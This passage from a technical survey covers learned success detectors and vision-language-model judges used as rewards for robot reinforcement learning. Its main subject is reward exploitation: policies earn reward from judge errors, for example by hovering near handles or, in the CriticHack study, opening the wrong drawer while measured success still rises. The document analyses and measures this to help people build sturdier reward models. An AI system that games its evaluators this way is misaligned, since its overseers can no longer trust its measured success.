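| 2 | 3 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

When the classifier treats each state separately, the reward for failure states is only a novelty bonus. A neural network also generalises, so unfamiliar states that resemble the success examples can get more reward than other unfamiliar states. To test how much this helps, Li and colleagues scrambled a maze's coordinates so that neighbouring squares no longer had similar ones. MURAL performed worse than with the original coordinates but still solved the maze in most runs, while VICE failed.

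### Making the calculation affordable

Retraining the classifier twice took 15 to 21 seconds per state. At that rate, scoring the 1,000 steps in one round of training would take more than four hours.

MURAL uses MAML to avoid this, but its tasks are variations on a single dataset. Each task is the current data plus one extra copy of a state, labelled success or failure. Meta-training finds starting weights that can fit any of these datasets after one gradient step. To score a state, MURAL takes one gradient step from those weights for each label and combines the results as before.

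After meta-training, the single gradient step takes less than a hundredth of a second per state, which is 1,600 to 2,300 times faster than full retraining. A round of training takes 39 to 74 seconds, compared with 20 to 48 for an ordinary classifier. Ordinary training batches would usually leave out the single added state, so the program includes it in every batch with a reduced weight. When Li and colleagues skipped meta-training and took only the single gradient step, the policy learned much worse.

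The seven simulated tasks were two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a walking ant and a robot hand. MURAL did about as well as or better than a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance to the goal, and clearly better than methods that rewarded only novelty. In one maze it had visited only about 70% of the states by the end of training, which suggests that the success examples directed its exploration. The classifier's inputs were coordinates and joint positions, so these results don't show how well the method would work from camera images.

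Some competing methods moved closer to the goal but never reached it. Final distance from the goal, the measure used in VICE's original experiments, can therefore make a stuck policy look partially successful.

### Different routes to false reward

The few-shot classifier can fail when a new task depends on something that the earlier tasks trained it to ignore. Xie and colleagues varied the rope's colour and its position on the table, because only its shape mattered. If a user then wanted the rope in a certain shape inside a tray, five photographs might not be enough to train the classifier to check for the tray, and it could accept the right shape anywhere on the table. The classifier stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so the policy could keep exploiting this error.

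MURAL deliberately rewards unfamiliar failures, but the reward falls as the policy visits them. Repeated successes also lose reward, as they do in VICE. In the earlier bookshelf example, where the policy always used the left slot, the classifier's output for that slot fell to 0.33. MURAL's count-based formula gives about the same value when the data contain large, equal numbers of success examples and policy states. But it gives 0.5 to a state that appears nowhere in the data, even if it is a failure, so the policy would earn more for trying something new than for repeating a correct result. Older failures among the policy's states would reduce this effect, because fewer of the negatives would be successes at the left slot.

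A threshold like the one Xie and colleagues used wouldn't help here. Any threshold above 0.5 would remove the novelty bonus that makes MURAL explore, and in this example it would also remove the reward for the correct result.

One later method keeps CNML but uses it to choose practice goals: *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (2023).

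### Few-shot rewards in 2025 and 2026

*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) combines earlier tasks with negatives from the policy, much as Xie and colleagues had proposed. Its discriminator takes a demonstration and a state-action pair, and predicts whether the pair shows expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. The negatives include expert behaviour from other tasks and everything the current policy does. The reward also includes a term for moving closer to states an expert would visit.

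Across nine simulated tasks, this method averaged 81.2% success. A frozen discriminator trained only on demonstrations from many tasks averaged 14.6%, which Liu and Zhang attribute to the policy exploiting the discriminator. GAIL, which also trains on the policy's behaviour, averaged 35.9%. The comparison with the frozen discriminator doesn't show how much the negative examples from the policy help, because the new method also has the extra reward for approaching expert states. That reward is risky because the program treats one of the policy's states as an expert state when the discriminator is confident enough about it, so a false positive could attract the policy from nearby states.

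Other methods start from a much larger model. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model on 3,400 hours of video covering more than 350 tasks to estimate task progress, then adapts it to a new task with one demonstration. Policies trained with its rewards averaged 95.2% success on eight real tasks after about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of robot time, per task. In a separate comparison on three tasks, success fell from 85.0% to 63.2% without the adaptation, because the unadapted model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones.

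Robo-Dopamine rewards each step with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the estimated progress, and adds 1 when Φ reaches 0.95, which counts as completing the task. Like the bonuses in AIRL, the progress term doesn't change which policy is best. But a policy can still exploit the completion reward by reaching a state whose progress the model greatly overestimates.

Tan and colleagues offer an optional check for such errors. The model estimates progress once from the starting image and once from the goal image, and these estimates tend to disagree in unfamiliar states. When they do, the program mostly keeps its previous estimate. Unfamiliarity therefore reduces the influence of a new estimate, whereas in MURAL it earns a bonus. The check should make exploitation harder, but it can also fail to reward the policy for finding a new way to succeed.

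Even thousands of hours of successful demonstrations provide few examples of failure. In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) create failure examples by editing images from successful runs to show the wrong object, an empty gripper or an object that the robot hasn't released. They label a failure halfway through a task −0.5, but keep the label at 0.5 for a harmless change at the same point, such as a different background. The resulting policies succeeded in 71 of 80 real insertion attempts. The edits can only cover kinds of failure that the designers anticipated.

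A successful demonstration also contains some negatives, since the task is unfinished for most of it. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, use this to improve the instruction given to a vision-language model that judges success. They cut three to ten demonstrations into clips that end at different steps, and a second model repeatedly rewrites the instruction. Each version is scored by

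share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority. In one of Gumbsch and colleagues' tests with an unadapted model, the predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task. However, the weighting gives an instruction that rejects everything a score of 1.00, higher than the 0.99 for one that accepts every success and only 2% of the unfinished clips. The researchers therefore repeat the search from different starting points and keep the best result. The model also can't learn from clips of successful demonstrations what it looks like when the robot completes the motion with the wrong object.

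*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses five demonstrations to learn a short program instead of a neural classifier. The program calculates progress from the tracked positions of the gripper and objects. A language model proposes the program's structure, and a numerical search sets its thresholds and weights. The same reward worked without retraining on a real robot after changes in camera angle, position and object. A policy could still exploit tracking errors, but people can read the program and check what it rewards.

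*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies MAML to reward models for language models. It treats each user as a task and adapts the reward model to a new user's preferences from a few comparisons between answers. Each comparison includes a rejected answer as well as a preferred one, so the inner step has the negative information that Xie and colleagues had to supply through the outer loss.

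Some systems still use large labelled sets for individual tasks. Johannsmeier and Narang train a separate classifier for each of PAKT's four tasks because success looks different in each. *AutoEval* (2025), a system that tests robot policies without a person present, uses about 1,000 labelled images per scene to adapt a vision-language model. If the model's accuracy is too low, the designers run it on the robot, collect the images it misjudges and retrain it.

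## Vision-language models as success judges

PAKT and AutoEval need new labelled images for each task or scene. A vision-language model (VLM), trained on images or video together with text, can judge a new task from one written sentence, such as "close the drawer", without any change to its weights. The sentence determines which differences between images should count, as success examples do for an ordinary classifier.

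Using a general vision-language model as the judge saves most of the labelling, but the designers know less about its errors. A single-task classifier is trained on data that includes the task, the robot and the camera, whereas all three may be new to a general judge when a policy is already training on its outputs.

### From image similarity to a question

The early versions used CLIP, a 2021 model with one network for images and another for text. CLIP's training moved the vector for each image close to the vector for its caption. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used the cosine similarity g · v as the reward, where g is the vector for the task description and v is the vector for the current camera image, both scaled to length 1.

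The similarity also depends on things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the background. To reduce their influence, the user can add a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline sentence is "a humanoid robot". If b is the baseline's vector and P(v) is the point closest to v on the line through b and g, the reward becomes

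1 − ½ ‖α P(v) + (1 − α) v − g‖².

Setting α to 0 gives back the plain similarity. Raising α removes more of whatever doesn't lie along the line between the two sentences.

With this reward, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, with a 100% success rate. It managed hands on hips 64% of the time, and never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. One of the researchers judged the attempts, counting a success when the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time steps. The humanoid learned the five poses only with the largest public CLIP model. The pictures also had to look realistic. A policy learned to drive a cartoon car up a mountain only after Rocamonde and colleagues added textures to the scene.

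Cosine similarity has no natural threshold for counting a task as done. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) instead asked a VLM a question, such as whether the robot had successfully done the task. They called this format SuccessVQA, for visual question answering. Human raters marked the frame where each recording first showed success. A program then cut the recordings into short clips and labelled a clip "yes" if it ended in success. Du and colleagues used these clips to fine-tune a three-billion-parameter version of Flamingo. The fine-tuned model beat purpose-built reward models on unfamiliar instructions in a simulated house, and on new camera angles and extra objects with a real robot.

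A VLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives every possible token a probability. Designers can therefore use the probability of "yes" as p and set a threshold on it instead of accepting the written answer. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *VLAW* that their judge's written answers accepted 8 of the 18 failures among 40 robot attempts they had labelled by hand. They then required a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of false positives.

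### A judge as the only reward

The hardest test for a judge is a policy that starts with random actions and has no other source of reward. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 40 manipulation tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. The policies had no demonstrations, ground-truth rewards or success labels, so false rewards could easily outnumber correct ones early in training.

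SOLE-R1 is a vision-language model with eight billion parameters. For each judgement, it receives the written goal, the first camera frame, several recent frames and its previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed, followed by a progress score from −100 to 100. The program limits the score to a fixed range, multiplies it by a constant and uses the result as the reward.

Policies trained with SOLE-R1's rewards reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5's rewards and five for Gemini 3 Pro's. Both of those are general-purpose models from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. Policies trained with rewards from RoboReward and Robometer, two VLMs trained specifically to score robots, almost never succeeded outside one simulator, where their success rates exceeded 40% on four tasks.

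At each step, this reward reflects the current level of progress, so a policy can collect a lot of it without finishing the task, as with GAIL's positive reward. If the judge gives a moderate score whenever the gripper hovers beside a drawer handle, a policy may learn to keep hovering there, even though the judge never classifies the drawer as open. Schroeder and colleagues also tried rewarding changes in progress, as Robo-Dopamine does, and found that the simpler reward was good enough.

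### Exploited rewards and weak rewards

A success rate near zero doesn't show why training failed, which was the problem with the comparison between VICE and a frozen classifier. Schroeder and colleagues solve this problem by reporting two numbers for each final policy. Perceived success is the highest progress the judge predicts during an attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is the highest true reward during an attempt, averaged the same way.

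If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy has exploited the judge. If both are low, the judge correctly scores the task as unfinished, but its rewards are too flat or too noisy for the policy to improve. Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models came from exploitation, while most with SOLE-R1 came from weak rewards. In many of SOLE-R1's failures, the policy hovered near an object or kept tapping a handle while the predicted progress stayed low.

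Taking the highest prediction in each attempt makes exploitation look somewhat more common than it is, because a wrong prediction on one frame is enough to raise perceived success. But a manual review of 100 attempts found a similar difference between the models. The table shows the main cause of the failures under each judge.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
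| Couldn't determine an object's state from the available view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

In a typical false success, the gripper blocked the camera's view of an object, and the general-purpose models classified this as the gripper lifting the object. The earlier example of the covered lens is similar.

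The two problems call for different remedies, because a stricter judge can reduce exploitation but makes a weak reward even weaker.

In the test by Gumbsch and colleagues mentioned earlier, predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero. A simulated robot had to pick up a nut and fit it over a peg, but the unmodified VLM often classified the attempt as a success when the robot had only picked up the nut. Picking up the nut is a necessary step, but because it earned the same reward as finishing the task, the policy had little incentive to go further.

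On another task, moving a can, the same VLM accepted every success but also 26.1% of the unfinished clips. If it made errors at the same rates on whole attempts by a policy that succeeded 10% of the time, about 70% of the rewards would be false. After the automatic search for a better instruction described earlier, it accepted 68.8% of the successes and none of the unfinished clips. The zero was measured on the three demonstrations used in the search, so it doesn't establish the error rate on new failures. Still, policies trained with the new instructions did better, even though the judge now rejected almost a third of successes. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction, and about the same as with a hand-written success check.

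The best instructions didn't always describe the scene correctly. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM got the colour wrong when the gripper was next to the stick. An instruction that depends on such a mistake may stop working when the lighting or camera changes. Gumbsch and colleagues list overfitting to the demonstrations as a limitation.

### Manufactured failures

VLMs accept so many failures partly because the available robot recordings contain few failures. Open X-Embodiment, the largest public collection, has about a million demonstrations, and nearly all of them succeed. A judge trained on these needs negative examples from another source, as the few-shot classifier did.

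*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates examples of failure from the successful videos in two ways. The first is to keep the video and change the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove is a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. One model describes the video, others propose new instructions and grades, and a final check discards labels that don't fit. The second way is to keep the instruction and cut the video off before the task is done.

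The judge learns to grade each complete attempt from 1 to 5. Grade 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and 5 means the robot met every requirement. Lee and colleagues chose grades after a test in simulation, where policies learned much faster from a learned progress score than from a learned success-or-failure reward. In simulation, judges with smaller grading errors also tended to produce better policies.

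To measure the value of the manufactured failures, they trained a four-billion-parameter version on different data. The benchmark contains 2,831 attempts whose grades people have checked. The error is the average distance, in grades, between the judge's prediction and the correct grade. RoboArena, one part of the benchmark, contains real attempts by robot policies, with natural failures that people graded.

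| Training data | Error on whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successful videos and RoboArena attempts | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus changed instructions and cut videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training the judge without manufactured failures raised its overall error from the starting VLM's 1.032 to 1.450, even though the training data included some natural failures from RoboArena. Training with both kinds of manufactured failure lowered the error to 0.845.

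On natural failures (last column), training on manufactured failures made no useful difference. The error was 0.806 with the manufactured failures and 0.797 without them. Most of the overall improvement came from the other datasets in the benchmark, where the same process produced both the failures and the training examples. The test tasks were new and people had checked the labels, so the judge had done more than memorise answers. But the improvement from 1.450 to 0.845 is mainly evidence that it can recognise changed instructions and cut videos, and weaker evidence that it can recognise a policy's own mistakes.

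A video paired with a changed instruction always shows competent movement, and a video cut short shows a robot that was about to succeed. Neither shows a cup slipping out of the gripper. Several other systems play part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. This teaches a judge that progress can fall, but a dropped cup doesn't move like one being carefully put back.

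SOLE-R1's training data included failures with more realistic physics. In simulation, Schroeder and colleagues interrupted expert demonstrations with random actions, simulated the consequences, and sometimes had the robot recover. They calculated true progress from the distances between the gripper, the object and the goal. For real videos, where they couldn't rerun the scene, they reversed segments.

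One experiment trained the judge without the interrupted demonstrations, using only expert videos, including partly reversed ones. Policies then exploited the judge substantially more often. It overestimated progress when the gripper was near a handle or an object was lined up with its destination, even though nothing had been achieved. Reversed videos alone weren't enough to prevent exploitation, at least for this judge.

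A judge trained without written explanations gave flatter and noisier rewards, so more policies failed for lack of a useful signal. Removing general training on spatial relations and changes between images made exploitation more common, as did removing the interrupted demonstrations. These results suggest that exploitation depends on whether the judge can distinguish real progress from apparent progress, which requires both examples of failure and good general perception.

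### Rewards for robots that already have some skill

Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward's larger version, with eight billion parameters, on a real robot arm that had to put a toy monkey on a towel or open a drawer. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations of many tasks and sometimes succeeded at these two. They trained it for 6,000 steps with each source of reward, then tested it 20 times per task.

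| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model built for reasoning about robots and physical scenes, so its results show that general robot training doesn't guarantee a useful reward. RoboReward was clearly better, but its gap to the human reward is less certain because 75% and 50% are only 15 and 10 successes out of 20. The judges also differed in more than accuracy, since the person rewarded only success while the two models gave graded scores.

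*Robometer* raises two objections to this approach, the first of which is that its labels are hard to get. For a successful demonstration, the progress label can simply rise from 0 to 1 over the video. In a failed attempt, progress may rise, fall and rise again, and labelling every moment is expensive. RoboReward avoids some of this by grading only the end result, but it still needs a grade for each attempt, which most recordings of failed attempts lack.

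Robometer therefore also learns from comparisons. Nobody has to say how much progress a failed attempt made if the judge only has to learn that it was worse than a successful one. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success.

The progress term uses videos whose progress is known, and the success term trains the model to predict separately whether the task is done. The preference term gives the model two videos and one instruction, and penalises it for assigning a low probability to the better video.

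Some pairs contrast a success with a real failure at the same task. Others contrast videos of two different tasks, and the video that doesn't match the instruction also gets a progress target of zero. The rest contrast a normal video with a partly reversed one. Every video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. The full dataset contains over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failed attempts.

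The table shows how results change when the model is trained on progress alone, then with comparisons added, and finally with failed attempts added too. All results are on recordings from new settings. The first score measures whether predicted progress rises over a successful video. The second, Kendall's τ, measures how well the model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

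| Training | Rising progress | Ranking of attempts | Reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column hardly changes, while the ranking score doubles. A judge can follow a successful video almost perfectly and still give a failed one nearly the same reward, so tests on successful videos alone can't show whether a judge is safe to train against.

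Robometer's second objection is to the false positives described earlier, in which RoboReward gave top grades for handling the wrong object. In the robot trials, the judge also decided when an attempt was over, so a false top grade both rewarded the mistake and stopped the robot before it could do the actual task.

Training with each judge started from the same policy, which succeeded in 20% of attempts. After at most 45 minutes of practice, the success rate was 85% (17 of 20 attempts) with Robometer and 55% (11 of 20) with the smaller version of RoboReward. On a two-stage task, where the judge's output also determined when the second stage began, the success rate reached 70% with Robometer. It stayed at 20% with RoboReward, partly because RoboReward's errors started the second stage at the wrong time.

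In SOLE-R1's experiments, by contrast, Robometer almost never led to success. The different starting policies probably explain much of the gap. In Robometer's trial, one attempt in five already succeeded, so the judge mainly had to tell those attempts from the failures. A random policy on a robot arm may never succeed, so the judge has to provide a usable signal from failures alone. Most recordings in robot datasets come from people or trained policies, so the judge has also had less random movement to learn from. Each comparison also comes from a team that developed one of the competing models, and nobody has tested all three models from both starting points.

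### How much real failure data a judge needs

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that manufactured failures can't replace recordings of robots behaving badly. They tested three reward models: ReWiND, which learns from reversed videos; GPT-5, prompted to estimate progress; and Robo-Dopamine. For each pair of real attempts at a task, they checked whether the model preferred the attempt that the human evaluator had scored higher.

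On simple tasks such as picking up and placing an object, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. On tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, agreement was only 52% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one recording, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. They had detected that the lid was moving to the right place but gave too little weight to how it got there.

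Tian and colleagues scored each attempt by adding up its rewards over time, which may have affected these figures. A long, clumsy attempt could outscore a short, clean one even if every individual reward was reasonable. That would be a flaw in how they combined the rewards, although a policy trained to maximise the same sum would also have an incentive to prolong its attempts. Adding up the rewards also can't explain why the rewards for the lid stayed high after the collision.

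They then gave GPT-5 examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it:

- Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference.
- Adding videos of real failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks, but didn't help on difficult ones.
- Adding a reward for each moment of the failed video improved agreement by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use.

These recordings had no moment-by-moment labels, so for each pair of attempts the researchers asked GPT-5 for ten sets of rewards. They kept one set that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had, and used its rewards for the worse attempt as the example.

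This is good evidence that a judge can use real failures. But the failures came from the tasks under test, so a team would need recordings of failures on each new task to get the same benefit. Tian and colleagues also measured the judge's agreement with people, not the performance of policies trained on the rewards.

Tian and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that VLMs have already learned from countless accidents and mistakes on the internet. They reply that videos of these rarely show robots and aren't labelled with the behaviour a user would reject. Another is that the models misjudge attempts because they lack information about touch and force. That can't be the whole explanation, because people judged the same attempts correctly without it. A third is that one could estimate the judge's uncertainty and trust it less in unfamiliar situations, as MURAL and Robo-Dopamine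 do in different ways. Tian and colleagues answer that a false-positive rate is extremely difficult to calibrate without any examples of failure. Their answer is convincing for the error rate itself, although a warning about unfamiliar states could still limit the damage.

The necessary failures may not have to come from a large shared collection. A policy in training also produces failures, and VICE uses these as negatives. The VLM judges described so far, however, stay fixed during reinforcement learning.

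Guo and colleagues have the policy make 50 real attempts on a robot at each of five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard, and a person labels each attempt when resetting the scene. They fine-tune the VLM judge on the first batch. They also train a second model to predict the video that a sequence of actions would produce, and use it to generate 500 imagined attempts per task. The policy then learns to copy the real successes and the imagined attempts that the judge accepts.

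After two rounds, the average success rate rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. Copying only the real successes raised it to 75.2%. As with the re-adapted reward model, learning in rounds gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the judge.

The video model had the same bias as the judges. When its training data included expert demonstrations but not the policy's attempts, it predicted success for 11 of 20 interactions that had failed. Adding those attempts reduced this to one. Even a perfect judge will accept an imagined video of a success that would not have happened.

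### Current models as judges

General-purpose models have improved greatly since GPT-5, but their judgements still depend heavily on the setting. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) compared how well models available in October 2026 could tell successful robot attempts from failed ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%.

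| Judge | SO-101 robot arm | Other laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's starting model | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Robometer | 67.7% | 59.8% |

RoboJev is a VLM that Chen trained on 52,598 robot recordings, including some from the SO-101 robot arm. The training improved its judgements of that arm but not of unfamiliar robots, where the starting model did slightly better. The general-purpose models used four frames from each attempt, while RoboJev and its starting model used ten, plus any final views from other cameras, so small differences between the two groups don't mean much.

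Robometer's poor results are partly due to its cut-off of 0.5. On unfamiliar robots, its balanced accuracy with that cut-off is only 59.8%, yet it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 82% of the time. A team using Robometer to end attempts would need some labelled examples from its own robot to choose a better cut-off.

Scale alone doesn't seem to solve the remaining problems. Larger CLIP models were much better judges than smaller ones, but *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era (2026)*, a survey, finds that larger and smaller versions of the same recent model score about the same. It also finds that VLMs detect dropped objects far more often than objects placed in the wrong location.

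Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which errors a policy would encounter. A judge that accepts 96% of successes and 40% of failures scores 78%, and so does one that accepts 60% of successes and 4% of failures. If a policy succeeds in one attempt out of ten, 79% of the first judge's rewards would be false, compared with 38% of the second's. On unfamiliar robots, RoboJev often gave probabilities that were too low, which tends to produce missed successes rather than false ones. Chen built the software for using RoboJev's verdicts as rewards but has not yet trained a policy on them, and warns that a policy could exploit their errors.

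## When task success and wrong-object failures rise together: CriticHack

Before trusting a reward model, a robotics team can check that its scores separate successes from failures, and then that the robot's success rate rises during training. Luo and colleagues (not the group behind HIL-SERL) report in *CriticHack* (October 2026) that a reward model can meet both conditions even though training with it makes the robot handle the wrong object more often. They call it a wrong-object failure when the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction didn't name and the requested task fails.

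### Two tasks with independent labels

In the drawer task, the robot is told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer falls short of that and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. In the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. It is a wrong-object failure if the robot instead puts a decoy cube there, either a blue one or one that is almost the same red. All remaining attempts count as other failures.

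Both tasks run in a simulator that records the exact position of every drawer and cube. Luo and colleagues label each attempt from these records, which the reward model never receives.

The robot uses a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a short sequence of actions remains. The main drawer policy had learned only from demonstrations before Luo and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning, in 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Robometer, whose weights stayed frozen, received eight camera frames from each attempt, and the reward was the probability of success it predicted at the last frame.

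In the control runs, the reward was the simulator's own completion signal. This was the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. The initial policy, training algorithm and number of attempts were the same as in the Robometer runs.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the increase in each rate during training, in percentage points, averaged over the runs.

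| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With Robometer, task success rose from about 17% to 27%, but wrong-object failures also grew from 17% of all failures to 34%. A team that measured only success would conclude that training was working. Every Robometer run raised the wrong-object rate by at least 9.2 points, while no control run in the table raised it by more than 4.1. Three further runs with each reward gave similar results.

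Robometer therefore had the same fault that its developers had criticised in RoboReward.

The published recipe adds a second incentive by penalizing the policy at every step until Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures crossed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The failures also crossed it earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. The policy could therefore incur a smaller total penalty by opening the wrong drawer than by doing the task.

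Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second initial policy and another drawer layout. Training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while training with a completion reward raised success by 13.3 and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6. The initial policy had already been trained on rewards from both Robometer and RoboReward, so this experiment isolates the effect of each reward less well.

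They also compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Most of the new successes and new wrong-object failures therefore came from attempts that had previously achieved little, rather than from one outcome replacing the other.

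The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Luo and colleagues built a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet and tested the policies on it without further training. Each row of this table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly certain but its size is not. There were too few trials to show whether the success rates differ.

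### Why the overall score looked good

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, measures how well a model's scores separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850. When Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing. For the other failures, it was 0.914.

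The overall figure is a weighted average of the other two, because each comparison pairs a success with one failure. If λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures, then

AUROC (all failures) = λ · AUROC (wrong-object) + (1 − λ) · AUROC (other).

The 512 attempts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ is 72/424, or 0.17:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

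The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, and 0.93 if Robometer had separated the two perfectly. It is therefore a poor measure of the errors that mattered most here. Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification, which *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes as good average performance that conceals poor performance on a subset.

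To test how Robometer used the instruction, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score of attempts that opened the middle drawer fell from 0.68 to 0.01. With "open the top drawer", these attempts averaged 0.75, while attempts that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores distinguished drawer-opening from cup-lifting but did not reliably favor the correct drawer. RoboReward also gave slightly higher scores to the wrong drawer in this test, 4.91 against 4.83 out of 5.

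The training data probably contributed. In most of the mismatched video-instruction pairs that *Robometer* uses, the video and the instruction differ in much more than which of several similar objects the robot should handle, so a model can reject the pairs without learning to tell those objects apart.

### How optimisation reweights the initial policy

Robometer scored wrong-object failures slightly below successes on average, 0.61 against 0.64. To see why training increased them anyway, consider a policy trained with a KL penalty. Let π₀ be the initial policy's probability distribution over whole attempts τ, r(τ) the reward for an attempt and β the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

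E_π[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Now define a new distribution that multiplies each attempt's initial probability by exp(r/β):

π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r(τ) = β log Z + β log(π_β(τ)/π₀(τ)).

Substituting this for r in the objective makes the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_β. The best policy is therefore π_β, the initial policy reweighted by exp(r/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives this result for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for the full sequences of steps an agent takes.

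In the drawer task, the initial shares were 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-object failures and 68.7% other failures. The overall mean score was 0.32, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for the other failures. At β = 1, the weights are e^0.64 = 1.90, e^0.61 = 1.84 and e^0.18 = 1.20. Multiplying the shares by these weights gives 0.33, 0.26 and 0.82, which sum to 1.41. Dividing by that sum gives new shares of 23%, 18% and 58%. The table repeats the calculation for weaker penalties, which allow stronger optimisation.

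| | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| β = 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| β = 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| β = 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| β = 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

As the penalty weakens, an outcome's share grows while its score is above the policy's current average. The average starts at 0.32 because many failures score low. Wrong-object failures score 0.61, so their share grows at first, even if successes score higher. It shrinks once the average passes 0.61, near β = 0.1.

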